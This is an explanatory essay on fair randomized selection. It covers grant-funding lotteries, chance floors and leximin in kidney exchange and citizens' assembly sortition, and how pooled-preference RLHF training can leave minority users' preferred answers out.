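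One reason to allocate research funding by lottery is to save time. Reviewers can argue for hours over two proposals of about the same quality, and a British government unit that studies research funding says a lottery lets them "agree to disagree". Lotteries might also help unusual ideas that split opinion. Most of these schemes give every proposal in the draw the same chance, so they are weighted only in that a proposal's chance depends on which group it falls into.

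The problem is that a small change in one score at the edge of the middle group can greatly change proposals' chances. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight proposals and two grants. Proposal 8 is the best and gets a grant automatically. Proposals 6 and 7 are in the draw for the other grant, with a 50% chance each. If one reviewer then gives proposal 5 one more point, it joins the draw. Its chance rises from zero to 33%, and proposals 6 and 7 each lose 17 percentage points although their scores haven't changed.

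So a lottery meant to make small differences in score matter less can make some of them matter a great deal. It is still less harsh than a strict ranking, where one point can move a proposal from no chance of funding to certain funding. But reviewers may end up arguing about which proposals qualify for the draw instead of which ones fit within the budget.

The Swiss foundation tried to choose more carefully which proposals enter the lottery. It gives each proposal a best estimate of its quality and a range of plausible values. With $k$ grants to award, it sets the funding line at the $k$th highest best estimate. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and holds a lottery with equal chances among the rest.

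This can be even less stable in extreme cases. Suppose there are two grants and four proposals. Proposals A and B have ranges of 5 to 10 and best estimates of 9 and 5, while C and D have ranges of 0 to 5 and best estimates of 3. The line is at 5, which touches all four ranges, so each proposal has a 50% chance. If B's best estimate rises by just 0.01, to 5.01, the line rises with it, C and D fall below it, and A and B are certain to get grants. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) call this jump from a completely random choice to a completely fixed one "maximal instability" and prove that it can happen under both the Swiss method and a simple draw above a threshold.

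MERIT, a 2025 design for awarding grants, uses only each proposal's range. If two ranges overlap, it assumes either proposal might be better. It then sets the chances of funding to maximise the expected number of truly best proposals funded, assuming the least favourable true order the ranges allow. When two proposals overlap and there is one grant, always funding the first could mean always funding the worse one. A fair coin toss would fund the better one half the time, whichever it is, so MERIT gives each an even chance. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting another whose whole range is higher.

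The worst-case assumption is essential here. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder who knows the probability of every possible error can always do as well with a fixed choice, consistent with the earlier result that a lottery's average can't exceed its best outcome. MERIT is for a funder who doesn't trust such probabilities. This argument for lotteries under uncertainty is more precise than Jain and colleagues' version, but it depends on the funder wanting protection against the worst case, and not every funder does.

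Oddly, a larger budget can reduce a proposal's chance of funding under MERIT. Suppose proposal A has a range of 7 to 9, B has a range of 1 to 8, and C and D both have ranges of 2 to 4. With one grant, only A or B could be the best proposal, so each has a 50% chance. With two grants, A is certain to be in the top two, and B, C or D could be the other. MERIT therefore funds A and gives the rest a 33% chance each, so the second grant lowers B's chance from 50% to 33%. The 2025 paper proves that no rule can always meet MERIT's worst-case goal and avoid this.

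MERIT can also be sensitive to a single review. Goldberg and colleagues (2026) used real reviews from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, to simulate choosing which accepted papers to present as talks. Under both MERIT and the Swiss method, changing one review score by one point could change a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

They therefore propose a rule in which chances rise steadily with quality. If $u_i$ is the estimated quality of proposal $i$, its chance is

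$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \max\{0,\ w u_i + b\}\}.$$

The slope $w$ controls how much quality matters, and $b$ raises or lowers all the chances so that they add up to the number of grants. For the hospital with two treatments and weights of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, a slope of 10 gives chances of 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. A slope of 20 gives 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0%. The expected total is 1.97 with a slope of 10 and 1.98 with a slope of 20, compared with 1.99 for always treating the top two.

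This rule, called the Clipped Linear Lottery, limits how much any one review can change a proposal's chance of funding. Suppose each proposal has three reviews on a scale from 1 to 10, and the slope is 1.5 when quality is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One extra point from one reviewer then raises a proposal's chance by at most 5.6 percentage points. If 1,000 people apply for 100 grants, the total quality of the funded proposals could be up to 15 units below the maximum, where a perfect proposal counts as one unit. That is a large possible loss, but any rule with the same limit on how far chances can shift would have a worst-case loss of at least 13.5 units.

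The smooth rule can conflict with MERIT's guarantee never to fund a proposal while rejecting a clearly better one. If the ranges are too narrow to overlap, the guarantee requires selecting proposals strictly in order, so a tiny change can swap two proposals at the cut-off. A funder has to decide which of the two to relax.

The Clipped Linear Lottery also fails Broome's demand that every claim get some chance, because it gives no chance to proposals below a certain quality. A rule called softmax bases each proposal's chance on an exponential function of its quality, so no proposal's chance is exactly zero. In Goldberg and colleagues' tests, softmax lost more quality than the Clipped Linear Lottery at every level of smoothness. A funder could reasonably decide that giving a hopeless proposal a one-in-a-million chance does not justify this loss.

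## How can an optimiser be made to give everyone a chance, and what does it cost?

The most direct method is a chance floor, a constraint requiring every eligible person's selection probability to reach a set minimum. Suppose the hospital with two treatments and weights of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 decides that each patient must have at least a 10% chance. It then solves

$$\max \sum_i w_i p_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i = 2, \quad 0.1 \le p_i \le 1.$$

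Patient 1 is still certain of treatment, patients 3, 4 and 5 each get the minimum 10% chance, and patient 2 gets the remaining 70%. The floor gives three more people a chance and lowers the expected total by 0.3%, from 1.99 to 1.984. Staff could carry this out by treating patient 1 and drawing the other name from a hat with seven tickets for patient 2 and one each for patients 3, 4 and 5.

The maximum is still at a corner, because the total is still linear in the chances. But the floor cuts off the old corners, where every chance was 0% or 100%. At each new corner, one patient has a 100% chance, one has 70% and three have 10% each.

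Raising the floor by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.0006 until the floor reaches 25%. Patient 2 then has only the minimum chance, so any further increase has to come from patient 1 and lowers the total by 0.0010 per point. At 40%, everyone has the same chance and the total is 1.96. The floor can't go higher because there are only two treatments for five people.

A floor on people's chances can only cover those who are included in at least one feasible allocation. If a kidney exchange set a floor for a patient with no compatible donor, the optimisation problem would have no solution.

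### Could the hospital just change the weights?

The shadow price of a constraint is the amount by which the best total falls for each unit of tightening. Raising patient 3's minimum by one percentage point takes a point from patient 2 and lowers the total by $0.01 \times (0.99-0.98)$, so the shadow price of patient 3's floor is 0.01. The shadow prices for patients 4 and 5 are 0.02 and 0.03.

Adding these prices to the weights raises patients 3, 4 and 5 to 0.99, level with patient 2. A floor therefore works like a bonus for weaker cases, similar to the priority multipliers in kidney exchange, but the bonus is exactly large enough to create a tie.

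The new weights still don't determine how often the hospital should choose each patient. With four patients tied at 0.99, drawing from the hat is optimal, but so is choosing patient 2 every time. If the hospital rounded patient 5's bonus up to 0.031, patient 5 would be certain of treatment and patients 2, 3 and 4 would have no chance. No set of weights alone guarantees chances of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, so the hospital has to impose its requirement directly on the chances.

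Floors can lower the objective much more in other problems. In the four-patient kidney exchange, suppose the programme arranges the ring of patients 2, 3 and 4 with probability $x$, and the swap between patients 1 and 2 otherwise. The patients' chances are then $(1-x,\,1,\,x,\,x)$ and the expected number of transplants is $2+x$. A 10% floor lowers the expected number from 3 to 2.9, or by 3.3%. The shadow price of patient 1's floor is one transplant, because patients 3 and 4 both go without a kidney whenever patient 1 gets one.

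### Why a quota for a group isn't enough

Many programmes set a minimum for a group instead of for each person. Suppose the hospital must give at least one of its two treatments to someone in the group of patients 3, 4 and 5. The best choice is then patients 1 and 3, with a total of 1.98. The hospital meets its quota every time, and the group's average chance is 33%, but patients 4 and 5 still have no chance, and patient 2 now has none either.

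The hospital can meet the group quota without a lottery. The quota requires $p_3+p_4+p_5 \ge 1$, which a fixed choice satisfies by giving one of those three patients a chance of 1 and the other two a chance of 0. But a 10% floor for all five patients forces the hospital to hold a lottery, because a fixed choice can give only two patients a chance of 1 and leaves the others with 0.

*The Price of Fairness in Bipartite Matching* (Castera, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2024) studies how many matches are lost when matching people to jobs must be fair to groups. One of its standards, opportunity fairness, gives every group the same fraction of the jobs its members could fill if no other group were competing. If fractional matches are allowed, this never reduces the number of people matched when there are two groups. With $K$ groups, the largest possible number of matches can be up to $K-1$ times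 the number under opportunity fairness, so the worst case for five groups is a loss of three-quarters of the matches. The paper deliberately describes each matching only by how many people it places from each group, so a programme could accept that loss to meet the standard and still leave the same individuals out every time.

*Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* also describes a limit on how far individual patients' chances can spread around the average. (The printed inequality is reversed, so as written it would require chances to differ by some minimum amount.) Limiting the spread is closer to what an excluded patient needs than a group quota is. But it doesn't guarantee every patient a minimum chance, because one patient with no chance may add too little to the total spread to break the limit.

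### Maximising something other than the sum

A hospital that doesn't want to pick a number for the floor can change the objective instead. Leximin puts the lowest chances first, and the Nash product multiplies everyone's chances together. Economists often place both in the alpha-fair family, which maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{or} \quad \sum_i \log p_i \ \text{ when } \alpha = 1.$$

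With $\alpha=0$ this objective is the sum of the chances, and with $\alpha=1$ it ranks lotteries as the Nash product does. As $\alpha$ grows, the result approaches leximin. The square-root objective that gave each of the five hospital patients about a 40% chance is a weighted version with $\alpha=\tfrac12$.

Chang and colleagues compare several objectives on the four-patient exchange. Maximising the sum, $2+x$, gives $x=1$, which leaves patient 1 with no chance. Maximising the Nash product, $(1-x)x^2$, gives $x=\tfrac23$, and leximin gives $x=\tfrac12$. For any positive $\alpha$, the best $x$ satisfies $x/(1-x)=2^{1/\alpha}$.

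We can do the same calculation for John Taurek's drug, which can save either one person or five others. The 2 in the formula becomes a 5.

| Objective | Patient 1's chance of a kidney | Expected transplants | Single person's chance of the drug | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum ($\alpha=0$) | 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| $\alpha=\tfrac12$ | 20.0% | 2.80 | 3.8% | 4.85 |
| Nash product ($\alpha=1$) | 33.3% | 2.67 | 16.7% | 4.33 |
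| $\alpha=2$ | 41.4% | 2.59 | 30.9% | 3.76 |
| Leximin | 50.0% | 2.50 | 50.0% | 3.00 |

In Taurek's case, leximin produces his coin toss, the Nash product produces a lottery with one ticket per person, and maximising the sum saves the larger group. A programmer choosing between these objectives therefore takes a side, perhaps unknowingly, in philosophers' dispute over whether the number of people saved should matter.

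Every positive $\alpha$ gives patient 1 some chance, but it can be tiny. With $\alpha=0.1$, it is about one in a thousand.

Leximin and the plain Nash product also ignore the weights, so they would give all five hospital patients a 40% chance even if patient 5's weight were 0.01. One remedy is to multiply each person's term in the alpha-fair sum by their weight. With $\alpha=1$, the hospital maximises $\sum_i w_i \log p_i$, which gives the patients chances proportional to their weights (40.8%, 40.4%, 40.0%, 39.6% and 39.2%). If the weights measure the strength of people's claims, this is Broome's weighted lottery.

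An objective designed to promote equality can still exclude someone. In another of Chang and colleagues' examples, patient 1 can get a kidney only in a ring with patients 2 and 3. Patient 2 could instead join a ring with patients 4 and 5, and patient 3 could join one with patients 6 and 7. The programme can arrange either the first ring, which gives three transplants, or the other two, which give six but leave out patient 1.

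Leximin gives patient 1 a 50% chance of a transplant, which lowers the expected number of transplants to 4.5. The Nash product gives patient 1 a 20% chance, which lowers the expected number only to 5.4. The Gini index is lowest when patient 1 has no chance, because giving patient 1 a small chance would lower the chances of patients 4 to 7 but not those of patients 2 and 3, and these new gaps would raise the index.

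### When the objectives agree

If one lottery is best for all of these objectives, nobody has to choose between them. Chang and colleagues prove that such a lottery exists if every acceptable plan serves the same number of people and the plans have a property called submodularity, a kind of diminishing return. Roughly, adding a person to a large group raises the number of its members who can be served together by no more than adding the same person to a smaller group within it would.

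The largest plans in an exchange with only two-way swaps meet both conditions. The lowest chance under the leximin lottery is then at least as high as under any other lottery, and so is the sum of the two lowest chances, the sum of the three lowest, and so on. The leximin lottery therefore has the highest Nash product and the lowest Gini index.

Leximin doesn't always make everyone's chances equal. In an example from García-Soriano and Bonchi, four people apply for three jobs. Only the first applicant can do the first job, and the other three compete for the remaining two. An employer could give everybody a two-thirds chance, but only by leaving the first job empty a third of the time. Leximin gives the first applicant a job every time and the other three a two-thirds chance each. This fills all the jobs without lowering the other applicants' chances.

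### Building the lottery

A large exchange can have far too many possible allocations to list, so a program has to find the few that a good lottery will use. The standard technique is column generation, which alternates between two problems. The first is to find the best lottery over a short list of allocations. The second is to find an allocation that would improve the lottery if added to the list.

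For example, suppose the hospital wants to maximise the lowest of its five patients' chances, and starts with only the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {1, 5}. Its best option is to choose each pair with probability one third, which makes the lowest chance 33.3%.

The program then calculates a shadow price for each patient, like those of the floors, which measures how much that patient's requirement holds down the result. The shadow price is 1/3 each for patients 2 and 5, 1/6 each for patients 3 and 4, who are always treated together, and zero for patient 1, who already has a two-thirds chance.

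The second step is an ordinary weighted maximisation with the prices as weights. Each pair on the list has a total price of 1/3, but {2, 5} totals 2/3, so the program adds it. The best lottery over the four pairs now gives {3, 4} a 40% probability and the others 20% each, so every patient has a 40% chance. The prices are now 1/5 for everyone and every possible pair totals 2/5, so no unlisted pair could improve the lottery. The hospital has found an optimal lottery using four of the ten possible pairs.

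The same software that excluded people can build a lottery that gives them a chance. It runs repeatedly, each time with more weight on whoever the current lottery serves worst. For the Nash product, person $i$'s weight is proportional to $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is their chance under the current lottery, so someone with a 5% chance gets ten times the weight of someone with a 50% chance.

Demeulemeester and colleagues use this method for a wide range of problems. To get the full leximin lottery, their program raises the lowest chance as far as it can, fixes the chances that can't go any higher, and repeats this for everyone else. Once all the chances are fixed, the lottery needs at most $n+1$ allocations to produce them for $n$ people.

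### A cheaper draw

Random serial dictatorship avoids most of this calculation. The program puts the people in a random order and goes down the list. For each person, it discards any remaining solutions that exclude them, unless none would be left.

If the weights are whole numbers, a single solver run is enough. The program adds a bonus of 1/2 to the first person's weight, 1/4 to the second's, 1/8 to the third's, and so on. The bonuses add up to less than 1, so they can't make a worse solution beat a better one. Each bonus is larger than all the later ones combined, so the bonuses of people further down the order can't outweigh the bonus of someone above them.

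In the four-patient exchange, if both plans count as acceptable, patient 1 gets a kidney whenever they come before patients 3 and 4 in the order. That happens a third of the time, the same chance as under the Nash product. Patient 2's position doesn't matter, because both plans include patient 2.

Anyone included in at least one acceptable solution has at least a one in $n$ chance of being selected, where $n$ is the number of people, because that is their chance of coming first. Picking uniformly among the acceptable solutions doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the acceptable solutions are to select person 1 alone, person 2 alone, person 3 alone, or persons 2 and 3 together. A uniform draw gives person 1 a 25% chance, which is less than one in three.

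Random serial dictatorship is easy to carry out, but working out someone's exact chance under it can be extremely hard. An organisation that wanted to tell people their chances might have to estimate them by repeating the draw thousands of times.

### How well the methods perform

Demeulemeester and colleagues compared the methods on simulated kidney exchanges with 10 to 70 patient-donor pairs and cycles of up to three pairs. Leximin and the Nash product each did nearly as well as possible by the other's standard. Under random serial dictatorship, the lowest chance of selection was at least 40% of the best achievable in every pool. Under a uniform draw from all the optimal plans, it was below 5% of the best achievable in 30 of the 50 largest pools.

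| Task, with 70 pairs | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Find one optimal plan | 0.03 |
| Sort patients into always, never and sometimes | 1.05 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 0.05 |
| Leximin | 1.70 |
| Nash product | 14.43 |
| List all the optimal plans for a uniform draw | 115.55 |

The computing times for random serial dictatorship, leximin and the Nash product exclude the initial sorting. Even so, computing time is a weak reason for a programme that runs a few times a year to leave some people with no chance.

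The second test scheduled 10 to 25 jobs on one machine to minimise their total lateness. If two one-hour jobs are both due in an hour, one of them will be an hour late whichever goes first, so the two schedules tie. The owners care about how late their jobs are, so the test measured how much better each owner could expect to do than in their worst optimal schedule, rather than just their chance of selection.

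Random serial dictatorship did about as well here as leximin did by the Nash product's standard and the Nash product did by leximin's. Shuffling the order of the variables, which had worked badly for kidney exchange, worked better as the problems grew. Demeulemeester and colleagues suggest this may be because a job can be slightly late, whereas a patient can't get part of a kidney. The calculations were slower. Leximin took an average of 20 seconds in one set of problems with 25 jobs, and the Nash product took 142 seconds in another.

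These lotteries only choose among solutions that tie for the best total, so patients 3, 4 and 5 in the hospital example would still have no chance. To give them a chance, the hospital has to accept near-optimal allocations too.

Suppose the hospital accepts any pair whose total is within 1.6% of the best. Six of the ten pairs qualify, and each includes patient 1 or patient 2. The leximin lottery over those six gives patients 1 and 2 a 50% chance each and the others 33.3% each. The expected total is 1.965, slightly better than the 1.96 from drawing two names at random. No outcome of the leximin lottery can be more than 1.6% below the best, while a random draw could select patients 4 and 5, whose total is 3% below it.

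### What it costs in kidney exchange

Chang and colleagues prove that in a kidney exchange programme with two-way and three-way exchanges, any patient who belongs to at least one possible exchange can be included in a plan that treats at most three fewer patients than the largest plan does.

The example with seven patients is the worst case. To include patient 1, the programme replaces two rings of three patients with one, a loss of three patients. If it also allowed four-way exchanges, including one patient could mean replacing three rings of four with one, a loss of eight. The maximum loss doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so it matters less in large programmes.

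In Chang and colleagues' 25 test pools, the largest plans without chains treated 47.5 patients on average, so treating three fewer would be a reduction of about 6%. The programme usually didn't need to give up that many. In about half the pools, it could give everyone who belonged to an exchange some chance by using plans at most one transplant short of the maximum.

Choosing by lottery among the best plans doesn't lower the objective in a single run, but it might leave a worse mix of patients for later runs. The researchers' simulations of 25 months of arrivals showed no sign of this. With three-way exchanges allowed, ordinary solver runs matched 1,531.3 pairs on average and the leximin lottery matched 1,531.5. The lottery reduced the average wait among matched pairs from 2.94 months to 2.80, and the wait that 10% of them exceeded from 8.0 months to 7.5. Shuffling the problem before each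 run shortened waits by about as much, probably because a patient who was unlucky in one month's shuffle got a new shuffle the next month.

### Choosing a citizens' assembly

Organisers of citizens' assemblies already use leximin to choose their panels. A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected members of the public who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers invite a large random sample of the population to volunteer. Some kinds of people volunteer more often than others, so the organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education, and a program chooses volunteers so that the panel meets every quota.

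Every valid panel has the same number of members, so a fairer lottery leaves no seats empty. But the quotas only protect groups, so individual volunteers can still have almost no chance.

This was common under an older selection method developed by the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) compared methods on 47 real assembly lotteries. The lowest chance that any volunteer had in each lottery had a median of 0.1% with the older method and 5.2% with leximin.

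Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, found a similar gap in nine sets of volunteers. In eight of them, the lowest chance of selection under the older method was at most 3% of the best achievable minimum. Every volunteer in all nine sets belonged to at least one valid panel, so the quotas themselves didn't exclude anyone.

Leximin has a different drawback, which is that it rewards lying. Adding numbers to one of Baharav and Flanigan's examples shows why. An assembly needs 20 members, of whom ten must be rural and ten urban, and ten must be graduates and ten not. The 1,000 volunteers are 250 rural non-graduates, 250 urban graduates, 499 urban non-graduates and one rural graduate. To meet the quotas, a panel must have equal numbers of rural graduates and urban non-graduates, so an urban non-graduate can get a seat only if the rural graduate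 does too.

Leximin raises the lowest chances by putting the rural graduate on every panel, which gives each urban non-graduate a chance of 1 in 499. If an urban graduate falsely claims to be rural, there appear to be two rural graduates. Leximin puts both on every panel, so the liar's chance rises from 3.6% to 100%.

Making the highest chance as low as possible removes the reward for lying, but it doesn't help people with low chances. The rural graduate would be on only 4% of panels, each with one urban non-graduate. The highest chance would be the same if one urban non-graduate got that seat every time and the other 498 had no chance.

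The problem is worse in practice, because sometimes the quotas can only be met by putting one particular volunteer on every panel. That volunteer's chance is then 100% whatever the organisers do, so trying to minimise the highest chance has no effect on anyone else's. In eight of Baharav and Flanigan's nine sets of volunteers, this objective gave somebody a chance that rounded to zero.

They propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which penalises both extremes. With $k$ seats and $n$ volunteers, the average chance is $k/n$, and the organisers minimise

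$$\frac{\max_i p_i}{k/n} + \gamma\,\frac{k/n}{\min_i p_i},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much low chances matter compared with high ones. The results below use $\gamma=1$ and share each group's chances equally among its members.

| Objective | Rural graduate's chance | Each urban non-graduate's chance | Liar's chance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 0.20% | 3.6% to 100% |
| Goldilocks | 45% | 0.09% | 3.8% to 32% |
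| Lowest possible maximum | 4% | 0.008% | 4.0% to 4.0% |

Goldilocks still leaves a large reward for lying in this deliberately awkward case, but it did much better on nine sets of real volunteers. Its lowest chance was at least 70% of the best achievable in all nine sets, and its highest chance was within 10% of the lowest possible maximum in eight. In one set, leximin's highest chance was 3.5 times the lowest possible maximum. Organisers who can check people's answers may still prefer leximin, since the case for Goldilocks depends mostly on volunteers being able to lie.

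### Spreading the lottery over more panels

Two lotteries can give everyone the same chance and still differ in who can be chosen together. Suppose an organiser must choose two people from Ann, Bob, Carl and Dee. Tossing a coin to choose either Ann and Bob or Carl and Dee gives each person a 50% chance, and so does drawing one of the six possible pairs at random. But only the random draw can choose Ann and Carl together.

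Column generation tends to produce lotteries like the coin toss, because it stops once it has found enough panels to give people the right chances. This hardly matters to kidney patients, who mainly care whether they get a kidney, but it matters for an assembly, which is supposed to bring different kinds of people together.

De Azevedo and Gölz tested this by removing the quotas for one characteristic at a time and checking whether the panels still met them. For many characteristics, the lotteries from column generation never produced a panel that met the removed quotas, although valid panels that met them existed.

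Their alternative is to choose the lottery with the most entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the result is. If the quotas are the only constraints, this gives every valid panel the same probability. The program counts valid panels efficiently and uses the counts to guide the draw. Redrawing names at random until a panel met all the quotas would give the same probabilities, but would take far too long. The program produced a panel for 78 of 86 real assemblies within 20 minutes.

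Everyone who belongs to a valid panel has some chance under this method, but that chance can be very small. The median lowest chance was 0.8%, compared with 0.1% for the older method and 5.2% for leximin.

A second version of the method takes the leximin chances as a target and spreads the lottery over as many panels as possible while bringing people's chances close to that target. Its panels had about 10% more distinct combinations of characteristics than those from column generation with the same target. But it is slower, and finished for only 48 of the 86 assemblies. Some of those runs had time for only a couple of rounds of adjustment, so the chances they produced were still some way from the target.

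Some organisers make the final draw public by publishing a list of 1,000 panels and picking one with a lottery machine. Volunteers can work out their chances by counting the panels they are on. But if the program draws the listed panels independently, a volunteer with a 0.02% chance will be on none of them about 82% of the time, and so has no chance once the list is fixed. A list of 10,000 panels needs only one more digit from the machine and reduces that risk to about 14%.

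## Does training AI on pooled preferences leave some people out?

The people who run a kidney programme know what their patients want, but the developers of a language model have to ask. They show people pairs of answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model to give more answers like the ones people chose. The model learns from everybody's choices together and usually ends up answering everyone in the same way.

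Suppose 60% of users who ask for comments on their short stories like frank ones and 40% like gentle ones, and neither group is mistaken. Unlike a hospital with too few kidneys for its patients, a model could give gentle comments to everyone who wants them. If the 40% never get them, it is because of how the developer trained the model.

### From many people's choices to one reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer $x$ a score $r(x)$. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, as the survey about kidney patients did, and assumes that people choose $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(r(x)-r(y))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The best-fitting scores maximise

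$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\bigl(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\bigr).$$

The developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores.

Each comparison adds one term to this sum, so someone who makes 50 comparisons counts ten times as much as someone who makes five. If a group makes up 10% of users but supplies 2% of the comparisons, it has 2% of the influence. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the result the reward of a "mythical user". Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF picks the answer with the highest Borda score, which is the share of its comparisons that the answer wins.

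If everyone makes the same number of comparisons and always picks their favourite, frank comments win 60% of the time. The best-fitting difference in reward between frank and gentle comments is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A model that maximises this reward gives frank comments every time, so the 40% who prefer gentle comments never get them. It would do the same if the split were 51 to 49. Collecting more comparisons would make the developer surer of the split but wouldn't change this outcome.

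The pooled reward may not even maximise the average benefit. Suppose the majority value frank comments at 1 and gentle ones at 0.7, while the minority value frank comments at 0 and gentle ones at 1. Gölz and colleagues assume that people choose more reliably when they care more, so let each person choose an answer with probability $\sigma(10 \times \text{the difference in value})$. The majority then choose frank comments 95% of the time, and the minority almost never do. Frank comments win 57% of the comparisons and so get the higher reward, but their average value is 0.60, against 0.82 for gentle ones.

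Gölz and colleagues call the ratio of these averages, here 1.37, the distortion. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can always avoid distortion, because the data don't fully show how much people care. When people's choices are very reliable, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice the lowest worst-case distortion any method can achieve.

### What the penalty changes

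In practice, developers also penalise the model for drifting from the version they started with. The penalty grows with the difference between the two models' probabilities for each answer. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show what this does when there are two possible answers. If a fraction $p$ of people prefer an answer, the trained model gives it with probability proportional to

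$$\pi_{\text{start}} \times p^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model's probability and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Typical values of $\beta$ are between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises people's preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. An 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% when $\beta = 0.1$.

For the 60/40 split, I calculate these chances of a gentle comment:

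| Strength of penalty ($\beta$) | Starting model gentle 90% of the time | 50% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 40% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

The penalty keeps an answer's chance above zero if the starting model had any chance of giving it, for the same reason that the square root did in the hospital example. But a 1.7% chance does little for a user who asks once, and it falls to zero if the service always picks the most probable answer. The penalty also preserves the starting model's tendencies, which may be unrelated to what anybody wants.

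### Do trained models behave like this?

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*) trained three language models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. In the main experiments, every training label favoured the same side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the researchers had excluded from training.

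More worryingly, the models became harder to steer. Before training, they could usually answer from either point of view when told to. By the end, one of them, Llama-3.1, could almost never do so on multiple-choice questions, and could no longer identify which answer expressed which view. A user who asked for the other side would still have got the view the model was trained on. The ability to write free-text arguments for the other side lasted longer but also declined.

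The labels in these experiments were unanimous, so the results show how a one-sided reward affects a model, not how labels split 60/40 would. The formula suggests that the two effects may be similar when the penalty is weak.

In a larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that expressed different values, then gave the same prompts to 21 models. In every country, people's choices ranged widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. The models' answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive, and covered only 41% of people's preference scores. The study doesn't isolate preference training as the cause, since the text that models first learn from could have the same slant.

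People can be left out even before anyone states a preference. Developers usually get the answers that people compare by sampling from a model. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, a set of four sampled answers included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. People who want such an answer can't choose it if it isn't there, so the reward model can't learn that they want it. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

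Missing out on one's favourite answer isn't always a serious loss. In a small Malaysian study, *Hidden Consensus* (2026), 20 participants judged whether answers were acceptable. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. This suggests that many people whose favourite loses still get an answer they find acceptable, but also that training towards a single winner often discards other answers most people would accept.

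### Remedies

Several methods would give the 40% a better chance of gentle comments. The table assumes an even starting model and ignores the penalty except in the second row.

| Method | Majority get their favourite | Minority get their favourite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the pooled reward | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| The same, with a penalty of 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 59.7% |
| Match the spread of preferences | 60% | 40% | 52% |
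| Maximise the worst-off group's reward | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Personalise | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Matching the spread means giving each answer as often as people prefer it. Slocum and colleagues do this by splitting the penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that rewards closeness to the starting model. In tests on a chat model, this made answers more varied with less loss of quality than the usual method of making each word more random. The best results came between the usual penalty and a full match. Some disagreement in preference data is error, which a model that matched the data exactly would copy.

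Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose the target spread instead of taking it from the data, and add a penalty for moving away from it. With a 60/40 target, a reward gap of 0.41 and a strength of 1 for this second penalty, the minority's answer keeps a chance of about 31% however weak the ordinary penalty becomes. So far they have tried the method in only two settings with one small model, and in both it moved the model's answers closer to the target.

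*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposed fitting a separate reward for each group and maximising the lowest group average. In the example, this produces a coin toss, and would even if the minority were 1% of users instead of 40%. A follow-up, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), lets groups share part of what their reward models learn, which should help when a small group has supplied little data. In a preliminary dialogue test with a 1% minority, the minority's win rate was 34%, almost the same as the 33% under the older method.

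Matching the spread of preferences and protecting the worst-off group both lower average satisfaction, because the model's comments still don't depend on who is asking. Some people who want frank comments get gentle ones. Personalising the comments avoids this.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using a survey in which 3,369 people rated four coffees. They compared a single lottery over the coffees for everyone with lotteries that depended on a person's groups, such as age and coffee expertise. The single lottery was learned by a method with the best possible worst-case guarantee for the average. The worst-served group had a distortion (lower is better) of 1.28 with the single lottery and 1.08 with the group lotteries. Picking a coffee at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did better with random picks than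 with the lottery learned from everyone's pooled choices.

Random choice did much worse in the second test, where a language model playing various characters rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst group's distortion was 1.74 under random choice, compared with 1.36 for the single learned lottery and 1.07 for the group lotteries. Two of the six explanations were false, so random choice gave a false one a third of the time. Spreading chances more evenly is a good idea for coffee and short stories, but not for false explanations, because nobody has a claim to them.

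People belong to several groups at once, so ten groups could form up to 1,024 combinations. Brodkey and colleagues avoid training a separate policy for each combination by keeping one lottery per group and blending the lotteries for all of a user's groups. Two people in the same groups still get the same lottery, so someone with unusual tastes for their groups may be no better off.

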